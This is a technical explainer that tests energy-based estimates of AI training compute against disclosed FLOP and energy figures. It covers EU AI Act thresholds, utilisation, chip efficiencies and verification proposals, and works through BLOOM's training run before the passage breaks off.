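# Testing energy-based estimates of AI training compute against runs that disclosed their energy and FLOPs

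## What do FLOP counts, GPU-hours and energy figures measure?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format that allows fractions. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs to train.

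Regulators use FLOP counts because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the count before training starts. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. This classification brings extra duties, such as safety evaluations and incident reports. California has its own threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months.

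The developer counts its own training compute and must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold. It has to support the notification with evidence, but that evidence comes from its own records. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, note the risk that a provider might under-report to escape the duties.

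Energy use can also help check a FLOP count, because chips draw power to do arithmetic, so the energy that a run used limits how many FLOPs it can have performed. Erben and colleagues propose that a regulator infer hardware hours from a run's energy consumption, convert those into a FLOP estimate and compare it with the provider's own. The Act already requires providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. The proposal is one paragraph long and includes no worked example, but some developers have published both energy and FLOP figures for the same run, so the method can be tested.

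### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips multiply the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) by the values passing through the network and add up the results. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so passing one token forwards through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs.

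This forward pass produces a prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, explains why the backward pass costs twice as much. In each layer the chips have to compute how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and separately how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before. Either computation costs roughly as much as the forward pass did. So the backward pass comes to 4N and the two passes together to 6N. Over D training tokens the total is

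C ≈ 6 × N × D

Updating the parameters takes a negligible share of the compute, because developers usually accumulate the results from a large batch of text before each update.

N counts only active parameters, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. The formula omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the text, and the omitted amount grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of only about 6%. They would prefer the detailed calculation if developers began training mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

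Chips also carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which some profiling software counts as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, counts it as two, to match how chipmakers state the speed of their products. Mixing the two conventions introduces a factor-of-two error.

FLOP counts also deliberately leave out some arithmetic that the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends excluding this recomputation and the training of branches that the developer later discards. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models also let them exclude recomputation and exploratory research.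 These exclusions are reasonable if the count is meant to represent what went into the model's abilities, but the chips still used time and electricity for the excluded work.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based count needs no knowledge of the model's design:

C = number of chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

The first two terms multiply to give GPU-hours. One GPU-hour (or chip-hour, for accelerators that are not GPUs, such as Google's) is one accelerator chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy. GPU-hours alone are a poor guide to how much arithmetic a run performed, because chips differ so much in speed. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly eight times the 125 trillion of its V100, from 2017.

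The peak rate is the most FLOP/s that a chip can deliver at a given number format, according to its maker. The format is the number of bits that the chip uses to hold each number. Sixteen bits has been the standard for training, though some developers are moving to eight. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak rate, so assuming the wrong format can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one V100. Its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, and that alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of four. Datasheets also list higher peaks that apply only when many of the numbers are zero, and these don't belong in an ordinary training estimate.

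The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. So a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double its official FLOP count on the same chips in the same time.

Utilisation is the number of useful model FLOPs performed divided by the number the chips could have performed at their peak rate. It always falls well short of 100% because data arrives from memory more slowly than the arithmetic units can process it, chips wait for results from other chips across the network, and some steps cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large distributed runs, and cites a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that reached 43% to 52% when trying to maximise utilisation.

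The word "utilisation" causes confusion because monitoring software commonly uses it differently, to mean the share of time a chip is running anything at all. A chip can show 100% on that measure while delivering 40% of its peak rate.

A FLOP estimate based on GPU-hours depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model of about a billion parameters whose model card lists 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs. At 30%, an equally ordinary value, the same GPU-hours give about 4 × 10^23.

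A developer can measure utilisation during the run instead of assuming a value. The usual method is to record how many tokens the system processes per second, convert that to FLOPs per second using the model's operation count, and divide by the hardware's peak rate. A hardware-based count that uses this figure therefore mostly repeats the model-based count. The two counts are fully independent only when the utilisation figure comes from another source, typically experience with other runs, and the hardware-based count is then imprecise.

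### One small run, both ways

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and that this keeps 64 H100 chips occupied for three days. (The run is invented; the chip's figures are real.)

From the model, the count is 6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6.0 × 10^21 FLOPs.

The hardware-based estimate starts with 64 chips running for 72 hours, which is 4,608 GPU-hours, or 16.6 million chip-seconds. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.64 × 10^22 FLOPs. An outsider who assumes 30% utilisation gets 4.9 × 10^21, and one who assumes 50% gets 8.2 × 10^21. The model-based figure corresponds to about 37% utilisation. The full span of 20% to 60% gives a range of 3.3 × 10^21 to 9.8 × 10^21 FLOPs.

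### From the site's meter to the arithmetic units

Each chip has a rated power, or thermal design power, which its maker states in watts. The H100 is rated at 700 W. Chips usually draw less than their rated power, but an outsider can look up the rating. At 700 W, the 4,608 GPU-hours come to 3,226 kWh. This is chip energy, which includes only what the accelerators draw.

The servers that hold the accelerators also need power for ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Epoch AI estimates this overhead from NVIDIA's DGX H100 server, which is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.82 times the 5.6 kW that its eight chips account for. The building then uses more energy for cooling and loses some in its own electrical equipment. Total consumption, including the servers, is called facility energy. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's facility energy divided by the energy that its computing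 equipment uses. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.08 for 2025, from Google's published figures, and higher values for earlier years.

| Point of measurement | Invented run at rated power (kWh) | Share of the site's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site (facility energy) | 6,345 | 100% |
| Servers | 5,875 | 93% |
| Accelerators (chip energy) | 3,226 | 51% |

Of each joule that passes the site's meter, about 0.07 goes to cooling and electrical losses, 0.42 to the rest of the server, and 0.51 to the accelerators. These shares are rough because the 1.82 ratio compares one maximum rating with another, and servers in real use draw less than their maximum. A data centre with older cooling would also lose more than 0.07 to cooling and electrical losses. Still, a statement that a run "used 6,000 kWh" is ambiguous by nearly a factor of two unless the developer says whether the figure covers the whole site,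 the servers or only the accelerators.

The chip also uses part of the 0.51 joule to read and write its memory and to move numbers across the silicon. Another part leaks away or drives the chip's clock. This continues while the arithmetic units wait for data, so a run at low utilisation does not use proportionally less energy. The rest does arithmetic, some of which is recomputation that the official count omits or work that the developer repeated after a hardware failure.

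The example's 3,226 kWh was also calculated rather than measured. It is rated energy, which is GPU-hours multiplied by rated power, so it adds no information to the GPU-hours. Many published energy figures are of this kind. Metered energy is measured by an instrument and can test a FLOP count. Back-calculated energy cannot, because it is computed from the FLOP count itself and will agree with it even if the count is wrong.

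### How far the two counts disagree

The model-based and hardware-based counts should agree, and they roughly do. Epoch AI computed both for a handful of models, found that they differed by no more than a factor of 1.7, and advises expecting agreement within a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues report a 1.4-fold difference (± 0.68) for 23 models from Epoch AI's database. They keep the factor of 2 as the outer limit and conclude that a regulator would struggle to attribute a gap of that size to fraud. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

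Experts disagree on which count to trust more. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model whenever it has the details, because a hardware-based count usually depends on a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based count for regulation because it captures whatever the chips did, including unusual training methods that the simple formula would miss, and does not require a company to disclose its architecture and dataset size. Their suggested guidance is for providers to calculate both and report the harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the smaller of the two. They also warn that neither method gives the exact number, since driver settings and the way software compiles the calculation change what the hardware executes.

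The Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and lets the provider choose the method. A developer with its own logs may well achieve this. Outside estimates are less certain, and even the entries that Epoch AI labels "Confident" have a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 3 either way. A disclosed FLOP count therefore has its own error when compared with an energy-based range, and a miss by a factor of 1.5 is smaller than the difference that the two standard counting methods can produce for the same run.

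## How does an energy figure become a range of FLOPs?

An energy figure limits a FLOP count because a chip can do only so much arithmetic with each joule. (A joule is one watt for one second, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules.) Converting energy into FLOPs takes an estimate of how much of the energy reached the accelerators, and a figure for how much arithmetic they could have done with it:

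Chip energy = facility energy ÷ PUE × chips' share of the servers' energy

Ceiling = chip energy × rated efficiency

Working range = 20% to 60% of the ceiling

A chip's rated efficiency, in FLOPs per joule, is its peak rate in FLOPs per second divided by its rated power in joules per second. Multiplying a run's energy by this efficiency gives the ceiling, the number of FLOPs the run would have performed if its chips had used every joule at their rated efficiency. Training runs fall well short of this, so the working range assumes 20% to 60% utilisation, which Erben and colleagues consider usual for language models.

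A disclosed FLOP count can then be tested by dividing it by the ceiling. The result is the count's position, and a position between 20% and 60% is inside the working range. If a developer's energy figure covers only the accelerators, the first line of the recipe isn't needed, so it adds no error.

### Rated efficiencies

Dividing a chip's peak rate by its rated power gives FLOPs per joule. For the A100, the main training chip of 2020 to 2022, NVIDIA (2021) lists 312 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP is a trillion FLOPs) in 16-bit arithmetic and 400 W, or 0.78 TFLOP per joule. For the older V100, NVIDIA (2019) lists 125 TFLOP/s and 300 W, or 0.42 TFLOP per joule.

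The H100 is easier to get wrong. NVIDIA lists it at up to 700 W and 1,979 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk on the second figure. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster explains that the asterisk marks rates that assume sparsity (many of the numbers being zero), and that the ordinary rate is half as high. That is the 989 TFLOP/s used earlier, or 1.41 TFLOP per joule at 700 W. Using 1,979 instead would double every ceiling calculated for the H100.

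Estimates for Google's TPUs need a substitute for rated power, because *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on that chip, gives no thermal design power for TPU v3 or TPU v4. The paper reports the measured power of each chip and its memory while they ran Google's production applications. TPU v4 averaged 170 W, ranging from 121 W to 192 W across applications, and TPU v3 averaged 220 W, ranging from 175 W to 262 W.

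| Chip | Peak rate, 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | Power (W) | Efficiency (TFLOP per joule) | Ceiling per kWh of chip energy (FLOPs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 | 125 | 300, rated | 0.42 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| A100 | 312 | 400, rated | 0.78 | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| H100 | 989 | 700, rated | 1.41 | 5.1 × 10^18 |
| TPU v3 | 123 | 220, measured mean | 0.56 | 2.0 × 10^18 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 170, measured mean | 1.62 | 5.8 × 10^18 |

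The TPU rows, which divide by mean measured power, are not strictly comparable with the NVIDIA rows. Dividing by the highest measured power would lower TPU v4 to 1.43 and TPU v3 to 0.47, and dividing by Google's earlier 450 W rating would lower TPU v3 to 0.27. The mean is the better basis for these chips, because with the 450 W rating an ordinary TPU v3 run at 30% utilisation and the usual 220 W would have a position of 61%, just outside the working range.

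### One invented run, from kilowatt-hours to FLOPs

Suppose a developer trains a model on A100s at a site with a PUE of 1.25, and the site's electricity meter shows 500,000 kWh. An outsider can estimate the chips' share of server power from the DGX A100, NVIDIA's eight-chip server. NVIDIA (2020) gives its maximum power as 6.5 kW, and eight chips at 400 W account for 3.2 kW of that, or about half.

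| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server energy | 500,000 kWh ÷ 1.25 | 400,000 kWh |
| Chip energy | 400,000 kWh × 0.5 | 200,000 kWh, or 7.2 × 10^11 joules |
| Ceiling | 7.2 × 10^11 × 0.78 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Working range | 20% to 60% of the ceiling | 1.1 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^23 FLOPs |

If the developer disclosed 2.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, the position would be 36% and the count would pass. Counts of 1.2 × 10^23 or 3.3 × 10^23 would also pass. A count above 5.6 × 10^23 would exceed the ceiling and need a special explanation.

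### Position is usually higher than utilisation

The working range borrows its limits from utilisation, but position and utilisation are the same number only in a special case. The FLOPs performed are chip-seconds × peak rate × utilisation. Chip energy is chip-seconds × average power draw, so the ceiling is chip-seconds × average draw × peak rate ÷ rated power. Dividing the FLOPs by the ceiling gives

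Position = utilisation ÷ (average draw ÷ rated power)

The position equals the utilisation if the chips drew their rated power on average. Chips usually draw less, which makes the position higher than the utilisation. In *TPU v4*, Google's engineers measured the power draw of A100s running two benchmarks from MLPerf, an industry suite of standard training tasks. The chips averaged 380 W on BERT, a language model, and 273 W on ResNet, an image classifier, or 95% and 68% of their rated 400 W. An ordinary run at 50% utilisation would have a position of 53% at the higher draw and 73% at the lower one, and the recipe would fail it at 73%.

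Erben and colleagues' proposal to infer hardware hours from energy has the same problem. The method divides energy by average power draw, but an outsider who has no measurement of that draw will use rated power instead, which is higher. This gives too few hours and makes the FLOP estimate too low by the same proportion.

### Why a run can exceed the ceiling

A chip can exceed the ceiling, which is a ratio of two numbers on its data sheet. In the formula above, the position passes 100% whenever utilisation is higher than power draw as a fraction of rated power, for example at 60% utilisation and 55% of rated power.

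An operator can get more operations per joule from a chip by limiting its power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain why in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. As a chip's clock speeds up, its operations per second rise in proportion, but its power use rises faster. Slowing the clock therefore cuts power by a larger percentage than it cuts speed. If a limit cuts power by 40% and speed by 20%, for example, the chip does a third more operations per joule. NVIDIA has long supported power limits. Its product brief *Tesla V100 PCIe GPU Accelerator* describes a mode in which a data-centre manager caps the chip below its rated 250 W to get the best performance per watt. NVIDIA also describes the H100's 700 W as "configurable".

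Even the rated efficiency depends on which version of a chip is in the server. The figures in the table above are for modules that sit directly on the server's main board. NVIDIA also sells the A100 as a plug-in card with the same peak rate of 312 TFLOP/s, rated at 250 W or 300 W depending on its memory. The 250 W card is rated at 1.25 TFLOP per joule, 60% more than the module. Its true advantage is probably smaller, though an outsider who doesn't know which version a developer used can't say by how much. The card probably can't sustain its peak rate at 250 W, since even the 400 W module couldn't in Google's BERT test. The power cap held the module's clock to an average of 1,280 MHz, below the 1,410 MHz that the data sheet's peak assumes. The plug-in H100 NVL, at about 835 TFLOP/s and 350 W to 400 W, is rated at 2.1 to 2.4 TFLOP per joule, compared with 1.41 for the H100 module.

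Number formats matter more. The H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, without sparsity, is 1,979 TFLOP/s at the same 700 W, which doubles its rated efficiency to 2.83 TFLOP per joule. An 8-bit run at 40% utilisation would reach about 80% of the 16-bit ceiling, and one at 55% would exceed it. Where jobs in different formats share chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total. That rule also suits a ceiling, which should err on the high side.

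More exotic arithmetic could push the ratio much further. Erben and colleagues cite energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times for BitNet, a model design that replaces multiplications with binary operations and additions. If developers used such a design for large runs, an energy ceiling based on 16-bit arithmetic would be useless.

### Why energy alone gives no firm minimum

Google measured idle power at 90 W for TPU v4 and 123 W for TPU v3, in both cases more than half the chip's average draw under load. An idle cluster could therefore use a lot of energy without performing any FLOPs.

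Chips running a training job can also do very little arithmetic. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran small language models on single chips and fed them either 1 or 128 text samples at a time. With one sample, the A100 spent nearly all its time waiting for memory and drew 189 W at 0.4% utilisation, compared with 307 W at 28% utilisation for 128 samples. If the invented run had spent its 200,000 kWh of chip energy at the one-sample efficiency, it would have performed roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than a twentieth of the bottom of the working range.

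Nobody would train a large model that way on purpose, because the chips are expensive. The 20% at the bottom of the working range therefore rests on what developers have achieved and on their interest in not wasting money, not on a physical limit. This weakens the test for a regulator in particular, because a developer whose position is too low because it understated its FLOPs can always say that its software was inefficient.

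### How the errors combine

The full calculation from a site's meter has four uncertain inputs:

FLOPs = (facility energy ÷ PUE × chips' share) ÷ average draw × peak rate × utilisation

Each input multiplies or divides the result, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the answer by about 10%. The width of the range therefore depends on how uncertain each input is. For the invented run, suppose the outsider knows the meter reading and the type of chip but none of the other details.

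| Input | Plausible span | Spread (highest ÷ lowest) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Chips' share of server energy | 49% to 66% | 1.3 |
| Average draw, as a share of rated power | 68% to 95% | 1.4 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 60% | 3.0 |

The PUE range is an assumption. The accelerators' share of server power ranges from 49%, based on the DGX A100's maximum ratings, to 66%, which assumes that everything else in the server draws half its maximum. The range for the draw comes from the two MLPerf measurements.

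If all four errors were at their extremes and pushed the same way, the estimate would run from 1.0 × 10^23 to 7.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, a factor of about 7. That is unlikely because independent errors partly cancel. Combining the factors in the usual way (adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the root) gives a spread of about 3.4, and utilisation alone gives 3.0. An outsider who knew the utilisation but still had to guess the other three factors would have a spread of about 1.7. A meter on every chip would remove the errors in PUE and in the chips' share, but the spread would still be about 3.2 if utilisation were a guess.

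However, average draw tends to rise with utilisation, because doing more arithmetic takes more power. If the 20% run drew 68% of rated power and the 60% run drew 95%, the positions would run from 29% to 63%, a 2.2-fold spread instead of a 3-fold one. Metered energy may therefore narrow the range somewhat even without a utilisation figure, if someone has measured how draw varies with utilisation on that chip.

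The recipe's shortcuts also tend to make the ceiling too low. The recipe takes the chips' share from maximum ratings, which probably understates it, since fans, processors and network cards seldom all run at their maximum together. It also assumes that the chips drew their full rated power, which understates how long they ran. A typical run with a metered site total should therefore have a position somewhat above its real utilisation.

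This assumes that the outsider knows which chip and number format the developer used. Treating H100s as A100s makes the estimate too low by a factor of 1.8, and mistaking 8-bit arithmetic for 16-bit adds another factor of 2. These errors are larger than any others except those from utilisation, but a developer can remove them by disclosing the chip and number format, which are not very sensitive.

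### Replacing the constants with measurements

Baker and colleagues work out a more careful version of the same idea. They are concerned with international agreements on AI, under which one state might need to check that another isn't training a forbidden model. One requirement is to estimate how much computation took place in a known data centre, and to check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. They propose measuring the power draw of the chips over time and multiplying it at each moment by the chips' energy efficiency at that moment:

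Operations from time a to time b = ∫ P(t) × efficiency(M(t)) dt

P(t) is the power draw, and M(t) is the set of measurements needed to calculate the efficiency, such as temperature, active chip-hours, the type of cooling and the wear on the hardware. If the efficiency is constant, the integral simplifies to total energy × efficiency. The recipe for published runs is this special case, with a fixed fraction of the rated efficiency in place of a measured one.

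They warn that even with such sensors, an inspector cannot easily work out how fast a chip is computing, since utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. The chip's efficiency depends on the number format, how much the work moves data in and out of memory, how much current leaks through unused parts of the chip, and cooling. Weather can also have an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

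They propose fixing the type of workload and assuming that the operator wants the most useful operations per second that its power and temperature limits allow. Tests on the same kind of chip could then establish the efficiency for that workload, and they think the error might be small. The assumption can fail even when the operator isn't trying to deceive anyone, for instance when it gives up throughput to answer users faster. In some cases, the inspector might be left with two possible counts of a chip's operations, one if it was training a model and another if it was running one.

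They show how an operator could exploit this. Suppose one server could have performed either 100 FLOPs of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server either 200 of A or 100 of B. If the operator declares the 100-FLOP option on each server but runs the 200-FLOP option, it has declared 200 FLOPs and performed 400. To prevent this, they propose accepting only combinations of declarations that would have been an efficient use of the servers taken together.

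Recomputation is a separate difficulty because it uses power but declared FLOPs don't include it. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the allowed ratio of hardware operations to model operations. They expect that a cap strict enough to rule out recomputation would make training substantially less efficient.

Baker and colleagues also consider skipping the energy conversion. An inspector could count chip-hours, assume a high utilisation, and check whether the declared FLOPs would fill those hours. The assumed utilisation has to be high because an operator that exceeded it could hide the extra compute. But if the inspector assumes 60% and an honest operator manages 30%, half of that operator's chip-hours look unexplained. Baker and colleagues would handle this by estimating what utilisation is achievable in practice and, if necessary, giving the operator technical help to reach it. Another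 option is to compare the pattern of power draw over time with the pattern that the declared workload should produce.

Meter placement involves a trade-off between cost and error. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but the inspector must then estimate and subtract the consumption of processors, network equipment and cooling, which adds error. Measuring each chip avoids the subtraction but may require a device between every chip and its power supply, or thousands of devices in a large cluster. Someone also has to check for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Nobody has built such a system, and Baker and colleagues list modelling power for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem.

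Chipmakers can already measure efficiency on their own hardware. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports carbon emissions per utilised FLOP for several of Google's chips. The electricity part of those emissions equals the grid's emissions per unit of energy divided by the chip's measured performance per watt. Measured performance per watt combines rated efficiency and utilisation, so a developer that published it for a training run would remove the largest source of error in the recipe.

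### Energy figures that nobody measured

All of the above assumes metered energy. When the developer calculated the energy figure instead, the recipe tests something else.

With rated energy, the rated power appears once on the top and once on the bottom of the ceiling and cancels:

Ceiling = (GPU-hours × rated power) × (peak rate ÷ rated power) = GPU-hours × peak rate

Suppose the developer of the invented run had no meter and knew only that the run had used 500,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying by 400 W gives 200,000 kWh, which the recipe converts to a ceiling of 5.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. Multiplying 500,000 hours by 312 TFLOP/s gives the same number directly. Any other power rating, such as 300 W or 1,000 W, would also give the same answer as long as the developer and the tester both used it.

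Allowances for servers and cooling cancel in the same way. A developer may multiply rated chip energy by a server overhead and a PUE to get a site total, and the tester then divides by both. If the tester uses different values from the developer's, the result will be off by the ratio between them, but this error reflects only different assumptions about cooling or fans.

The GPU-hour test still has some value. It compares a cluster's records of chip time with a FLOP count that usually comes from the model's size and training data, and a developer's mistake in either could make them disagree. For rated energy, the position equals the utilisation, so the 20% to 60% range applies without correction for power draw.

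Back-calculated energy is worse. Here the developer starts from the FLOP count C and divides by an efficiency that it assumes, e, to get the energy. The tester multiplies by the rated efficiency, r, to get a ceiling of C × r ÷ e. Dividing C by that ceiling gives

Position = e ÷ r

C cancels out, so if the developer assumed 0.31 TFLOP per joule for A100s, the position is 40% whatever the model was and however many FLOPs the run actually took. If the developer halved its FLOP count, its energy figure would also halve and the position would stay at 40%.

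| Energy figure | How the developer obtained it | What the position equals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metered | Instrument readings during the run | Utilisation ÷ (average draw ÷ rated power) |
| Rated | GPU-hours × rated power | Utilisation |
| Back-calculated | FLOPs ÷ assumed efficiency | Assumed efficiency ÷ rated efficiency |

A developer can also multiply the run's GPU-hours by an average power it measured on another job. The result is closer to rated energy than to metered energy. The measured power corrects for the gap between rated and actual draw, but it gives no information about this run, so again only the GPU-hours are being tested.

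These distinctions affect how a regulator could use the energy figures the AI Act already requires. Because the Act accepts estimates, a provider can comply with a figure calculated from GPU-hours or from the FLOP count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own disclosures with one another would not detect fraudulent reporting, and that the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware to verify the disclosures directly.

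## Do BLOOM and Lucie 7B fall inside their ranges?

BLOOM's FLOP count is inside its working range, but Lucie 7B's is far below its own. BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter language model that BigScience, an open research collaboration, released in 2022. Lucie 7B has 7 billion parameters and comes from the OpenLLM-France consortium. Both groups trained their models on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with BLOOM using A100 chips and Lucie using newer H100s.

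BLOOM's energy figure is calculated from rated power. Lucie's is an average over all the jobs on Jean Zay's H100 partition (the part of the machine that holds those chips), based on readings the machine's operator took after the model was finished. Because neither figure comes from metering the training run, both tests mainly compare GPU-hours with FLOPs. For BLOOM, some power measurements of the cluster also allow a partial check of the method for converting a site's energy into FLOPs.

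### How BLOOM's energy figure came about

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) estimates the carbon emitted by training the model and splits the total into three parts.

| Part | Energy (kWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic | 433,196 | 24.69 | GPU-hours × rated power |
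| Idle | 256,646 | 14.6 | Measured power of the waiting cluster × length of the run |
| Embodied | none | 11.2 | Manufacturing estimates for servers and chips |
| Total | 689,842 | 50.5 | |

Embodied emissions come from making the equipment. Luccioni and colleagues estimated them from a manufacturer's figure for a similar server and an outside estimate for the chips, both spread over six years of use. Factories used the energy behind these emissions, so it doesn't belong in a FLOP estimate.

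Dynamic consumption is the energy attributed to running the training code. The run took 1,082,990 GPU-hours on A100s rated at 400 W, which gives exactly 433,196 kWh. The researchers used rated power because they could not track the chips' power draw throughout the run, and they defend this choice by noting that GPU utilisation was close to 100%. They probably mean the utilisation shown by monitoring software, because the chips ran at only about a third of their peak computing rate.

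BLOOM's figure of 1,082,990 GPU-hours looks sound. Its 384 chips would accumulate that many in 117.5 days, and the reported training time is a little over 118 days. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that the team also kept four spare servers. The GPU-hours match 384 chips, so they leave out the 32 chips in those spares, which would have added about 8%.

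### BLOOM's FLOP count and position

The token count needs some care. BigScience's dataset held about 341 billion tokens, and the team planned to train on all of it once. While training was under way, other researchers published evidence that large models benefit from more data than developers had been using, so BigScience trained on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text. That makes 366 billion. (The training settings also list 410 billion tokens, but this was an upper limit for the learning-rate schedule, and the run never reached it.)

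With 176.247 billion parameters, the simple formula gives

C ≈ 6 × 176.247 × 10^9 × 366 × 10^9 = 3.9 × 10^23 FLOPs

Leaving out the repeated text would give 3.6 × 10^23.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip energy | 433,196 kWh | 1.56 × 10^12 joules |
| Ceiling | 1.56 × 10^12 × 0.78 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs |
| Working range | 20% to 60% of the ceiling | 2.4 × 10^23 to 7.3 × 10^23 FLOPs |
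| Position | 3.9 × 10^23 ÷ 1.2 × 10^24 | 32% |

BLOOM falls well inside its range with either token count. The 400 W cancels out, as rated power does whenever the energy figure is calculated from it, so the 32% is the chips' utilisation.

There is also a gap within BigScience's own reporting. Le Scao and colleagues say they reached 156 TFLOP/s per chip in their fastest configuration, half the A100's peak, but 3.9 × 10^23 FLOPs averaged over the whole run is only 99 TFLOP/s per chip. At 156 TFLOP/s, BLOOM would have finished in about 75 days.

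Breakdowns explain little of this gap. One or two chips failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically, and a few software and storage problems stopped the run for only 5 to 10 hours each. Recomputation might explain more, because if the chips repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, they performed about 8N operations per token instead of 6N, and the average rises to 132 TFLOP/s. The rest could be the difference in speed between the best configuration and ordinary running.

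### Nearly half the power went to keeping the cluster ready

Luccioni and colleagues measured the power draw of Jean Zay's A100 partition in three states. With only the network, storage and cooling running, it drew 27 kW. Turning on the servers but leaving them idle added 64 kW. Training BLOOM added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW.

So 91 kW, or 46% of the power, went to keeping the cluster switched on. The PUE, which the researchers put at 1.2, makes the overhead look modest because it counts idle servers as computing equipment.

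If the cluster had sat idle for the whole length of the run, its meter would have shown about 257,000 kWh. The recipe, which divides by a PUE of 1.2 and assigns half of the result to the chips, would then give an estimate of 6 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 training FLOPs, even though no training had taken place.

The same thing happens when a finished model is waiting for users. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on 16 A100s in a commercial data centre and tracked the machine's energy use for about 18 days. In each ten-minute period with almost no requests, the machine still used around 0.28 kWh, an average of 1.7 kW. They estimate about three quarters of the machine's energy went to keeping the model in memory.

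### What happens to BLOOM's test with the extra energy included

Adding the idle energy to the dynamic energy gives 689,842 kWh, which is too high. A chip's rated power is the most it should draw in total, including its idle draw, so the 64 kW for idle servers counts the chips' idle draw a second time. At 400 W each, the 384 chips account for 154 kW. Adding the 91 kW of idle power makes 245 kW, but the whole system drew only 200 kW when measured. At 200 kW, the 2,820-hour run would have used about 564,000 kWh, which is probably the better estimate.

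An outsider who saw one of these numbers without an explanation could place BLOOM almost anywhere in the working range, or outside it.

| Energy figure | How the outsider treats it | Ceiling (FLOPs) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 433,196 kWh | As chip energy (correct) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 32% |
| 433,196 kWh | As server energy, half of it for the chips | 6.1 × 10^23 | 64% |
| 689,842 kWh | As chip energy | 1.9 × 10^24 | 20% |
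| 689,842 kWh | As site energy, using the recipe | 8.1 × 10^23 | 48% |
| 564,000 kWh | As site energy, using the recipe | 6.6 × 10^23 | 59% |

The positions differ by a factor of three, even though nobody disputes the run's FLOP count or GPU-hours. An honest developer would fail at 64% if chip energy were mistaken for server energy. Mistaking the larger total for chip energy would put BLOOM right at the lower limit.

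The last row is the closest to a real test from a site's meter. Its 59% is higher than it should be because the recipe assumes that the GPUs draw about half of the servers' power, based on the maximum ratings of NVIDIA's own server. Training added 109 kW to the idle servers' draw, and most of that must have gone to the GPUs, since Luccioni and colleagues put the CPUs' consumption at about a fortieth of the GPUs'. The GPUs also can't have averaged more than their rated 154 kW. They therefore drew roughly 109 kW to 154 kW of the servers' 173 kW, or 63% to 89%.

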